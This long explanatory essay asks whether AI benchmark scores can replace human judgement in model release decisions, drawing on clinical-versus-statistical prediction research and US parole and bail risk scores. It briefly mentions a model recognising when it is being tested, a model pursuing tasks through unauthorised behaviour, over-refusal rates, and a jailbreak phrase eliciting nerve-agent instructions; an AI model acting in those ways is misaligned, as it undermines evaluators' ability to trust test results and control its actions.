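# Whether benchmark scores can replace judgement about what an AI model should do

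## The question, and the argument for letting scores decide

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model before deciding whether to release it to the public. Much of this testing produces scores, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. One view is that good enough scores could settle the release decision, much as a pass mark settles an exam. The opposing view is that someone must still judge how a model ought to behave and how much risk the public should bear. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about forecasting, which has a long record in psychology and criminal justice.

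### Benchmarks, safety evaluations and release decisions

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks or conversations with a rule for marking the answers, and a benchmark score is a number that sums up how a model did. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that MLCommons, an industry association, built for general-purpose chatbots. The official version has 12,000 prompts, a thousand for each of twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime and chemical weapons to defamation and unqualified legal advice. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom ask outright while others offer a cover story. The chatbot answers each prompt once. A panel of other language models then sorts the answers into violating and non-violating, and the score is the percentage that violate.

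A safety evaluation is any test of whether a model tends to cause or contribute to harm. AILuminate is both a benchmark and a safety evaluation, but a mathematics benchmark has nothing to do with harm, and some safety evaluations aren't benchmarks because they have no fixed set of questions. In red teaming, for example, people attack a model by hand and follow up on whatever works. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes these evaluations as a common measuring instrument that is useful where time, expertise or resources are short but cannot meet every aim of evaluation.

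A release decision is the choice to deploy a model, deploy it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report that the company published with the model, shows one way to get from scores to that decision. For the most serious risks, Anthropic tests several versions of the model during training. It uses automated tests, attacks by outside experts and, for some models, trials that measure how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. It compares the findings with thresholds it set beforehand, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and chooses safeguards to match.

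Developers usually test a model more than once before deciding whether to release it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests. Sometimes the developer then holds the model back, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", explaining that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

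### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Tests of capability and tests of tendency measure different things. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A tendency, or propensity, is what the system actually does across situations. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but almost never do so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction.

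The mathematics differs too. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness with which success depends on the gap between them, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). More ability always helps. That fails for tendencies, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out, because one can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. They therefore multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

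P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of an acceptable band, and A scales the peak to 1. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a tendency to choose red must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight tendency is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the tendency can be much stronger and the model can still choose correctly. Across six families of models, tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted better than either alone.

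The band is harder to place for safety than for the pots, where money determines it. Anthropic reports how often each model gives a harmless answer to a harmful request, and how often it refuses an innocent one. Through the company's programming interface, Claude Sonnet 5 answered harmful requests harmlessly slightly more often than Opus 5 (96.65% against 96.34%), but it also refused more innocent requests (0.59% against 0.09%). Which model behaves better depends on how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer.

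For some years developers could avoid the question. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (January 2025) recounts how they relied on the argument that a model that cannot do dangerous things is safe to release. By this argument, if a model scored low on a biology quiz, its tendencies didn't matter. Developers can no longer argue this when their model is clearly capable of dangerous things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra anyway, so the case for its safety has to rest on how it behaves and on the safeguards around it.

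### Four failures in a thousand

Suppose a model fails 4 of 1,000 test conversations. The score is 0.4%, and that figure runs together three questions.

To estimate how often the model will fail in use, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose as a first correction multiplying the failure rate on a kind of request by how common that kind is among real users. Using a collection of real chatbot conversations, they estimate that about 5 in every 10,000 requests are about self-harm. If the thousand test conversations were all of this kind, the model's failure rate of 0.004 would imply about two failures in a million real conversations (0.004 × 0.0005). If they all involved hateful or toxic content, which accounts for 14 in 10,000 requests, the same rate would imply nearly six.

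Even this assumes that real requests are about as hard as the test ones, and developers often make the test harder on purpose. OpenAI builds one of its main safety tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The failure rate also depends on the setting. Opus 5 gave a harmful answer to 3.66% of Anthropic's harmful test requests through the bare API and to 1.46% on the company's website, where it has standing instructions and always reasons before it answers. Chance adds more uncertainty, since 4 failures in 1,000 independent trials are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run rate of about 1 to 10 in 1,000.

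Is the rate acceptable? AILuminate gives its top grade, Excellent, only to systems that violate the standard in at most 0.1% of answers, so 0.4% misses it. The lower grades depend on a reference system, which MLCommons takes from the best-scoring small models that anyone can download. With four failures in 1,000 answers, our model gets a Very Good if the reference fails 10 times in 1,000, a Good if it fails 4 times, a Fair if it fails twice, and a Poor if it fails only once. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) flags a system as unsuitable for deployment when 20% or more of its actions are unsafe. That is fifty times the rate in the example, though unsafe actions are not quite the same as bad replies.

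Failures also differ in severity, but AILuminate's overall score counts legal advice without a disclaimer as heavily as help with a nerve agent. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use.

Counting those 4 conversations as failures, and the other 996 as passes, depends on a standard that people wrote. For AILuminate, a working group wrote it. Under that standard, medical advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. A chatbot may write a story in which a bank robber urges on his accomplice, but it may not urge on a user. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team wrote the guidelines in line with US cultural norms. They also designed the marking panel to let few violations through, which means it flags many replies that the standard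 allows, so some of the 4 may not be failures. Developers' own tests depend on their own rules. OpenAI counts a response as safe if its policies do not disallow it. At Anthropic, in-house policy experts write the specifications for the longer test conversations, which the company grades against a separate rubric for each area of risk. A change of policy can therefore change the number of failures even if the model gives exactly the same replies.

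### The argument in five premises

The case for letting scores decide is stronger than these complications make it look. People under pressure to ship a product are poor judges of it, and a fixed rule at least stays the same from day to day.

1. On a fixed forecasting question, a statistical rule does at least as well as an expert.
2. Benchmark scores are such a rule for harmful behaviour after release.
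3. The link between score and behaviour survives when people use the score to decide.
4. Once the forecast is given, the decision follows without a further value judgement.
5. The score already settles what counts as wrong conduct.

Therefore benchmark scores can replace expert judgement in release decisions.

A statistical rule is a fixed formula that uses past frequencies to turn recorded data into a forecast. Insurers, for example, use one to estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the driver's age and record. Expert judgement is a forecast or decision that a trained person reaches informally. Premise 1 compares the two, as researchers have for decades. Premises 1, 2 and 3 are empirical claims, so data could in principle show any of them to be false.

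Premise 2 applies the finding to AI. An insurer's table is trusted because of the record of accidents that followed, and a benchmark score needs a similar record linking scores to later harm. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) separates two propositions that premise 2 joins: that a benchmark exists, and that it validates a claim about deployment. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' results on held-out tasks are encouraging for the premise, though these tasks are still tests rather than deployment.

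Premise 3 is about what happens once something depends on the score. Developers may then train towards the test, and a model may learn to recognise when it is being tested. MLCommons evidently takes the first danger seriously. It keeps the official prompts confidential, and it conceals the make-up of its marking panel so that nobody can use the panel as a filter to get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system.

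The last two premises concern what people ought to do or accept, so no record of outcomes could establish them alone. Premise 4 has a respectable precedent in safety engineering, where practitioners turn "acceptable" risk into a target probability of dangerous failure, as Yu and colleagues describe. On this view, someone weighs the trade-offs once, in advance and in public, and each later case only needs a calculation. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) disputes this view, arguing that any aggregate score already contains a weighting of missed dangers against needless refusals and an assumption about how common dangerous requests are. It says that a decision-maker who wants to use the score for a particular deployment has to propose and defend both again.

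Defenders of premise 5 can point to the written standard. MLCommons developed it in an open process and tells its human markers to apply it whatever their personal views, which is roughly what judges are expected to do with the law. Critics answer that people can come to treat a label as fact simply because it is in use. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites RealToxicityPrompts, a test that relies on a single automated tool to score hateful and toxic language and has become the presumed standard for toxicity despite known biases.

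The two kinds of premise are not entirely separate. Premise 2 depends on premise 5, because nobody can count harmful behaviour after release without first deciding which behaviour is harmful.

### Replacing judgement, informing it, and what lies between

The argument's conclusion, that scores replace judgement, is the strong claim. AILuminate's design comes close to it, since one of its stated goals is a single top-level grade to support yes-or-no decisions by people without technical training, such as whether to release a system. But AILuminate does not make the strong claim, because it also states that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

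Weaker claims give scores a smaller part, and on the weakest, scores inform a decision that people make on wider grounds. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, treats benchmark scores as one part of a package of evidence and calls for acceptable operating points to be specified separately for each area of use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed something similar in law. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that his scheme would make testing mandatory and let regulators decide whether a model's risks are unacceptable and, if so, block its release.

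A score can also constrain the decision. Under *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a system above the 20% line is unsuitable, but falling below it is not enough to justify release. A score can instead trigger a response such as a review or stricter safeguards. For example, crossing OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber capability did not stop Astra's release, but it led to heavier monitoring and tighter controls inside the company.

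Of these claims, only replacement needs all five premises. To inform a decision, a score only has to carry some information about later behaviour. Using a score as a veto requires that a bad score reliably indicate a problem and that someone can defend the threshold, though a good score may mean very little. A rough measure is enough for a trigger if a false alarm leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary review.

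An organisation can also move from a weak claim to the strong one without anybody arguing for it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become the de facto justification for deployment when people treat results from a narrow test as evidence of general safety.

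## Why statistical rules forecast better than experts

The evidence for premise 1, that a statistical rule forecasts at least as well as an expert, comes mostly from psychology, medicine and criminal justice. Researchers in these fields have compared formulas with professionals since the 1920s, and the professionals have rarely forecast more accurately. The harder questions are why this is so and whether the finding extends to AI models.

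### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the question its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert or a statistical rule forecasts more accurately when both combine the same facts about a person and only a few outcomes are possible, such as reoffending or not. Decisions about whether to parole a prisoner, admit an applicant to law school or keep a depressed patient in hospital to prevent suicide all depend on such forecasts.

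A formula can use any kind of fact, provided someone writes it down. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, allow a formula to use a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn". People still observe and record the facts, and the formula replaces only the step where someone combines them into a forecast in their head.

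Grove and Meehl think many professionals avoid the question when they reply that they use both methods and that the two complement each other. If a formula predicts that Jones will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the dean can't both admit and reject him. The same problem arises when a model's scores are good but an experienced reviewer expects trouble. A developer that wants scores only to inform its decision still needs to know which forecast has the better record.

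### A century of comparisons

The earliest comparison Meehl found was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board and drew up 21 yes-or-no factors, including a man's age group, his type of offence and whether he had held a job. He relied on expert opinion to decide which answers were favourable and gave each man a point for every favourable answer. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

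Burgess also had the opinions of prison psychiatrists, who sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht gives these hit rates for two of them, with ten points as the pass mark for Burgess's count:

| Forecaster | Correct when forecasting success | Correct when forecasting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
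| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The count did at least as well as either psychiatrist in both columns, though its margin over the better one in each was tiny. It also gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided. The high figures for success are partly due to the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the whole group. Vold's *Prediction Methods and Parole* (1931) applied Burgess's method to 1,192 Minnesota cases, in which 21.8% of the men violated parole. Forecasting success for all of them would have been right 78% of the time.

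Accounts of the Illinois study differ. Recht, following Meehl's book, says it covered 1,000 men. Grove and Meehl call that number a slip and say it covered 3,000, with 1,000 from each of three prisons. They also report that three psychiatrists took part, and were slightly better than the count at forecasting success and much worse at forecasting failure. Vold's tables from the study cover 1,000 men from Joliet, so the smaller number may describe one prison. Either way, a count that a clerk could do was competitive with the forecasts of professionals who had all 21 facts available.

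In later studies, experts failed to outperform formulas even when they had more information. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict the grades of first-year students. His formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both, plus further tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

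The widest gap between statistical and expert forecasts that Grove and Meehl describe comes from a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. The researcher combined 30 ratings into a scale. Some were as subjective as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Across 343 patients, the scale forecast the result correctly in about 81% of cases and the psychiatric staff in about 45%. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, because they also judged how well the treatment had worked.

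*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl count a win only where the gap was at least as large as that between a 50% and a 60% hit rate. By that standard, the formula won 64 studies, the expert won 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions. Recht reports that 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the expert.

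Premise 1 requires only that the rule do at least as well as the experts, so ties support it. The ties are also weaker evidence for experts than they seem, because the experts had more information than the formula in most of the 136 studies and never had less. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how well experts did against the formula. Grove had hoped to find areas in which experts excel, but the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common.

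### Why crude rules do so well

Burgess gave a past job the same weight as a past crime. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that such crude weights predict nearly as well as carefully fitted ones. Grove and Meehl cite his paper among many showing that equal weights, or even randomly scrambled ones, do remarkably well.

Suppose two facts, x and y, are measured on the same scale and correlated at 0.5, and the best formula is 2x + y. The simple sum x + y has a correlation of 0.98 with that formula, so it ranks people in almost the same order. Even if the two facts were unrelated, the correlation would be 0.95. The direction of each fact matters far more than its exact weight. Someone who wrongly counted y as a bad sign and used x − y would get a correlation of only 0.19. An expert who knows which facts matter, and whether each is a good or bad sign, therefore has most of what is needed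 to build a good formula.

Unlike fitted weights, equal weights can't be skewed by chance patterns in a particular sample. Grove and Meehl say that when the best weights differ a good deal between two clinics, equal weights will usually predict better at one clinic than weights fitted at the other. Within a single population, fitted weights predict better, and they gave the best results in the meta-analysis.

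If weights matter so little, slightly wrong weights can't be the main reason experts forecast worse than formulas. Grove and Meehl point to another fault, inconsistency. Unlike a formula, a person who sees the same facts twice may give two different forecasts.

### The best forecast is the group's rate

Recht, a computer scientist, adapts a proof by the statistician Abraham Wald to argue that statistical rules win almost by definition if one accepts the terms of Meehl's contest.

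Put everyone with identical recorded facts into one group. Neither the expert nor the rule has a recorded reason to treat two members differently, so everyone in the group gets the same forecast, p. Let y be 1 for a person who goes on to reoffend and 0 for a person who does not, and let S(p, y) be the penalty for forecasting p when the outcome is y. If a share q of the group reoffends, the average penalty for the group is

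q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0)

The average penalty over everybody is the mean of these group averages, weighted by group size. To minimise it, one minimises the average penalty in each group separately, which requires only q and the penalty rule.

A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, S(p, y) = (p − y)². In a group in which 30% reoffend, forecasting p costs on average

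0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21

The forecast with the lowest average squared error is the group's own reoffending rate, here 0.3. Forecasting 0.3 gives an error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0, which amounts to certainty that nobody will reoffend.

The same calculation shows how inconsistency makes forecasts worse. If an expert gives half of these men a 0.1 and the other half a 0.5, without knowing which are more likely to reoffend, the forecasts still average 0.3, but their average squared error is 0.25, which is worse than the table's. If the expert can tell the men apart, so that 10% of the first half reoffend and 50% of the second, the error falls to 0.17, which is better than the table's. In that case the expert has noticed something that the table lacks, and the table can include it once someone records it.

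Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the general lesson that the choice of how to score decisions determines which decision is best. Suppose the forecaster must say yes or no to whether each man in the same 30% group will reoffend. If all mistakes count equally, the best answer is "no", which is wrong 30% of the time. If a missed reoffender counts five times as much as a false alarm, "no" has an average penalty of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and "yes" has one of 0.7, so "yes" becomes the better answer even though the data haven't changed. A statistician can work out the best answer only after somebody has decided how much worse a missed reoffender is than a false alarm.

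The proof is about the best possible rule, but no one knows q until the outcomes are in, so a real rule has to estimate it from earlier cases. If those cases are a fair sample, estimating q from n of them adds q(1 − q)/n to the average Brier penalty. In the 30% group, using a hundred earlier cases adds about 0.002, but using only one adds 0.21, which doubles the penalty and makes the rule worse than always forecasting 0.5.

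In practice, most groups with identical data are also empty. Burgess's 21 factors allow more than two million combinations, and he had at most 3,000 men. Adding up the points let him sort them into at most 22 groups, but it meant treating rather different men as alike. Recht's argument explains why a good rule is hard to beat, but only the record of actual comparisons shows that rules as crude as this one are good enough.

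### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the best-known objection to relying on statistical rules. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, but the table has no entry for broken legs. Grove and Meehl accept that such cases could matter even though each kind is rare, because there may be many kinds, and together they could affect a sizable share of people.

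Meehl's answer was to record the exceptions too. When an expert claims that a case is different, someone should check how often the expert was right in earlier cases where they made that claim. If the expert did worse than the table on those cases, Meehl advises ignoring the claim.

Grove and Meehl also use arithmetic to argue that experts who overrule a statistical rule must usually be wrong. If an expert and a rule make 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts and disagree on 100, they get the same number right on the other 900. An expert who was right in 60 of the 100 disagreements would therefore finish 20 correct forecasts ahead. But the studies hardly ever find experts ahead.

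Grove and Meehl qualify this. An expert who disagrees with a formula has often just weighed the usual facts inconsistently, without spotting anything special. These errors could hide a smaller number of exceptions that the expert got right. If so, forbidding experts to make exceptions would lower their accuracy further. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this, and they suggest that experts overrule a formula only on very clear grounds. The broken leg provides such grounds because anyone can see the cast and nobody doubts that it will keep the professor at home.

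People who test AI models sometimes find something comparable. If a tester discovers a phrase that reliably makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, others can repeat the test, and it doesn't matter how well the model did on 12,000 other prompts. But other reviewers may not share a tester's impression that a model is evasive, and the connection between that impression and later harm is a guess. By Meehl's reasoning, a developer should give such impressions little weight until someone has counted how often they turn out to be right.

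### Which conditions a new model meets

Meehl did not want to do away with experts. His claim applies when a question has a short list of possible answers, someone can record the relevant facts, and people judge the forecasts by their average success. It also requires the future to resemble the past, and Recht thinks that assumption is often unsafe.

The condition about data is easier to meet for an AI model than for a prisoner, because developers can save every word of a test conversation and run the same test again. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed medical records, so statistical rules can use a growing range of facts.

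The condition that possible outcomes be listed in advance is harder to meet. Whether a reply violates a written standard has two possible answers, but nobody can list everything people might do with a model once they have it. Meehl considered expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. A benchmark that covers twelve kinds of hazard checks replies against a written standard instead, so it misses any hazard that nobody thought to list.

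Rates among similar cases can guide a one-off decision, such as whether to release a model. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected that a particular delinquent either will reoffend or won't, whatever the rate among others like him. Grove and Meehl answer with a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding one live round and a revolver holding five. He should take the gun with one round, even though he will never play again and there are no repeated games to average over. The same reasoning applies to a single release, but the developer needs some way of estimating the risk of each option, which the prisoner knows from the number of rounds in each gun.

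A parole board takes the violation rate from past prisoners, and the rate of harm for a new model would have to come from past models. These could be the previous version from the same company, all models of similar ability, or all models with the same benchmark score, and each group may give a different rate. Statisticians call the set of past cases used to calculate the rate the reference class, and choosing it is a problem in ordinary forecasts too. In Vold's Minnesota data, the violation rate was 24.7% for the state prison, 19.4% for the reformatory and 21.8% for both together, and each figure is correct for its own group.

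The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate. Grove and Meehl illustrate the difficulty of this by asking how likely Meehl, then 75, was to die within the year. Insurers have plenty of data on men his age. His heart condition raises the chance and his daily five-mile walk lowers it, but every added detail leaves fewer men to count. With AI models, narrowing the group leaves too few cases almost at once. Parole researchers had thousands of men to count, while the leading developers have released only dozens of models, and the older ones are poor guides to what the new ones can do. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the predictions become outdated. Retraining helps only if new outcomes keep arriving, and a model that nobody has used yet has none.

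A reviewer who distrusts the statistics because a model is new has the same reason to doubt their own judgement, since their experience also comes from older models. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill raised this problem in 1952, when he asked doctors who called every patient unique how they could then learn anything from earlier patients. Grove and Meehl similarly criticise clinics that refuse to use a formula developed elsewhere. If the formula was 20% more accurate than clinicians in the original studies and loses 10% in the new clinic, it is still ahead. However, their argument assumes that the formula starts with a large lead and that there is no specific reason to think the new group is very different from the old one. For AI models, nobody has yet measured such a lead on a scale like that of the parole studies, and a jump in ability is a specific reason to doubt that the old statistics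 still apply.

### Counting conversations instead of models

Defenders of scores can reply that each conversation should count as a case, because people come to harm through particular conversations. A popular chatbot has millions of them, so there is plenty of data. On this view, a statistical table built from conversations with earlier models applies to a new model just as well as a table built from one prison's inmates applies to a new prison with similar inmates.

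The reply is partly right. In Recht's proof, a case can be anything with recorded facts and an outcome, so a conversation qualifies. A developer can learn a good deal from a thousand test conversations about how often this model fails on prompts of that kind. But before release, the developer has only test conversations, which don't involve the public, and records of public use, which come from an older model. To forecast how the new model will behave in public, someone has to assume that one of these differences doesn't matter much, or that its effect is known.

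Conversations with one model also differ from parolees in that the same program produces all the replies. If one prisoner has a hidden flaw, the next may not have it, but a flaw in a model can appear in any conversation with a request that triggers it. Suppose that five earlier models had the same benchmark score as the new one, and that in public use they failed in 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 of every 1,000 conversations. With a million logged conversations for each model, those five rates would be very precise. But the developer would still have only five precedents for predicting the new model's failure rate, however many more conversations it logged from those five models.

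The developer can get the missing kind of data by releasing the model to a limited group and counting what happens. Similarly, Grove and Meehl recommend that a clinic that doubts a formula developed elsewhere have someone tally the hits and misses and look at the result after a few hundred cases. For common failures, this would soon show whether the benchmark or the reviewers had forecast better. Rare failures would take far longer. At two failures per million conversations, a developer would need about 1.5 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

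## Risk scores in parole, bail and sentencing

The comparisons that support premise 1 cover only the forecast. In a court or on a parole board, someone then has to act on it. American officials have acted on statistical forecasts since the 1930s, and their record shows whether better forecasts lead to better decisions and how much people still have to judge once they have a score.

### From parole tables to COMPAS

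Illinois was the first state to use Burgess's method officially. In the 1930s its prisons began to give the parole board a forecast for each man.

The US Parole Commission, which decided when federal prisoners could go free, adopted its own scoring rule, the Salient Factor Score, in the 1970s. In the 1981 version, a prisoner could earn up to ten points on six items, including past convictions, age at the time of the offence and dependence on heroin. A high total meant a good prospect for parole. The Commission combined the score with the seriousness of the offence in a grid. Each cell gave the range of months a prisoner would normally serve, and officials could depart from it if they gave reasons.

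Many early instruments used race openly. Race was one of only four factors in a Californian score as late as the 1970s, according to *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis on prediction in criminal justice. Later instruments dropped race and added factors that can change, such as employment, friends and drug use.

COMPAS, which the company Northpointe created in 1998, belongs to this later generation. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on several risks, including the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. Northpointe keeps the formula secret. *Psychological AI* says that COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables and that US courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants.

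The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is simpler and more open. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction then uses its own framework to turn these results into advice on release, bail and supervision. The forecast is made the same way everywhere, but two counties with different values can give different advice for the same result.

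Risk scores are now widely used in parole, bail and sentencing. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use them, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

### Simulated gains and measured ones

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Often the judge sets cash bail, a sum the defendant must put up to be released, and those who can't pay stay in jail.

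The most hopeful figures about these decisions come from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which trained an algorithm on New York City cases and estimated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. To get round this, the researchers relied partly on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. They could start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct is on record, and let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. They could then compare the results with those of the strict judges to see whether the algorithm had chosen better.

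In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without any rise in crime. It could also lower the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail at the same time. "Crime" here mostly means failing to return to court, the only risk that New York law let judges consider.

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a compulsory part of the bail decision, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared more than a million cases from before and after. The Intercept (2020) reports from her 2018 study that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson also found that the share of defendants who got out of jail rose only a little, presumably because many of the people now released without bail would have paid it.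 Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial both increased.

Virginia tried something similar in sentencing, after its legislature asked for a tool to pick out the safest 25% of drug and property offenders heading for prison so that judges could give them an alternative sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. In their fuller study of Virginia, they found that the scores led judges to give high scorers longer sentences and low scorers shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

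Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because other things change at the same time. Pretrial detention fell steeply in New Jersey after the state introduced risk assessment in 2017, but Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of wider reforms. A randomised trial in four Utah counties avoids this problem by randomly determining whether the judge saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests from the trial. Judges released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they saw the PSA and 18.3% when they did not.

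Showing judges the PSA's advice had a real effect, but their decisions still fell far short of it. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in roughly two-thirds of the cases. Judges who could not see this advice made the same decision about 20% of the time, and judges who could see it followed it about 28% of the time.

### Why judges overruled the scores

The New York simulation estimates what would happen if a rule decided every case, but no court has adopted such a policy. When judges can overrule the score, the gain depends on which cases they overrule. By Meehl's reasoning about the broken leg, someone should count how often they are right to do so. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) did this for bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, with most of them doing no better than chance. The other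 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of facts it lacked.

Much of the lost gain therefore looks like ordinary human error. Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar view. They trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and found that judges treat meaningless details as informative.

But some of the disagreement is about values. In Virginia, judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. They were following a long tradition of treating young people as less to blame. Age is one of the most useful inputs to a risk score, so a judge who refuses to punish people more for being young gives up much of the benefit of the forecast. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have counted such choices as mistakes. If so, the simulations overstated both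 how badly judges forecast and how much a score could improve their decisions.

Judges also face more blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for jailing someone who would have done no harm. In 1986 William Horton, a convicted murderer on weekend leave from a Massachusetts prison, absconded and later raped a woman and attacked her fiancé. Laufer recounts how George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign used the case against the state's governor, although most states had similar schemes and such crimes were extremely rare. A campaign could not use the case of a person jailed unnecessarily in the same way, because nobody can identify who would have done no harm if released.

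*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify harsh conditions that eased the pressure of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. *Judging Risk*, which combines sentencing data with a survey of judges, reports that the use of scores in Virginia is highly variable and that judges are divided over them. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment outside the courts in which employment caseworkers largely ignored a computer's suggestions about which programme would most help each jobseeker.

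Careless overrides are a good argument for making risk scores binding, and the best practical case for letting a score replace judgement. But binding scores would also end leniency for the young without anyone having argued that the leniency was wrong. AI developers who want to bind themselves to a benchmark score would first have to ask which of their past departures from the scores were errors and which reflected something the benchmark leaves out.

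### Two kinds of equal treatment

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score.

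Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because high-scoring defendants reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and confirmed both claims. She also proved that an imperfect score cannot treat two groups equally in both ways if one group reoffends more often than the other.

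The proof needs four quantities. Suppose a court flags everyone whose score is above some cutoff. For any group of defendants:

- p is the base rate of reoffending.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend.
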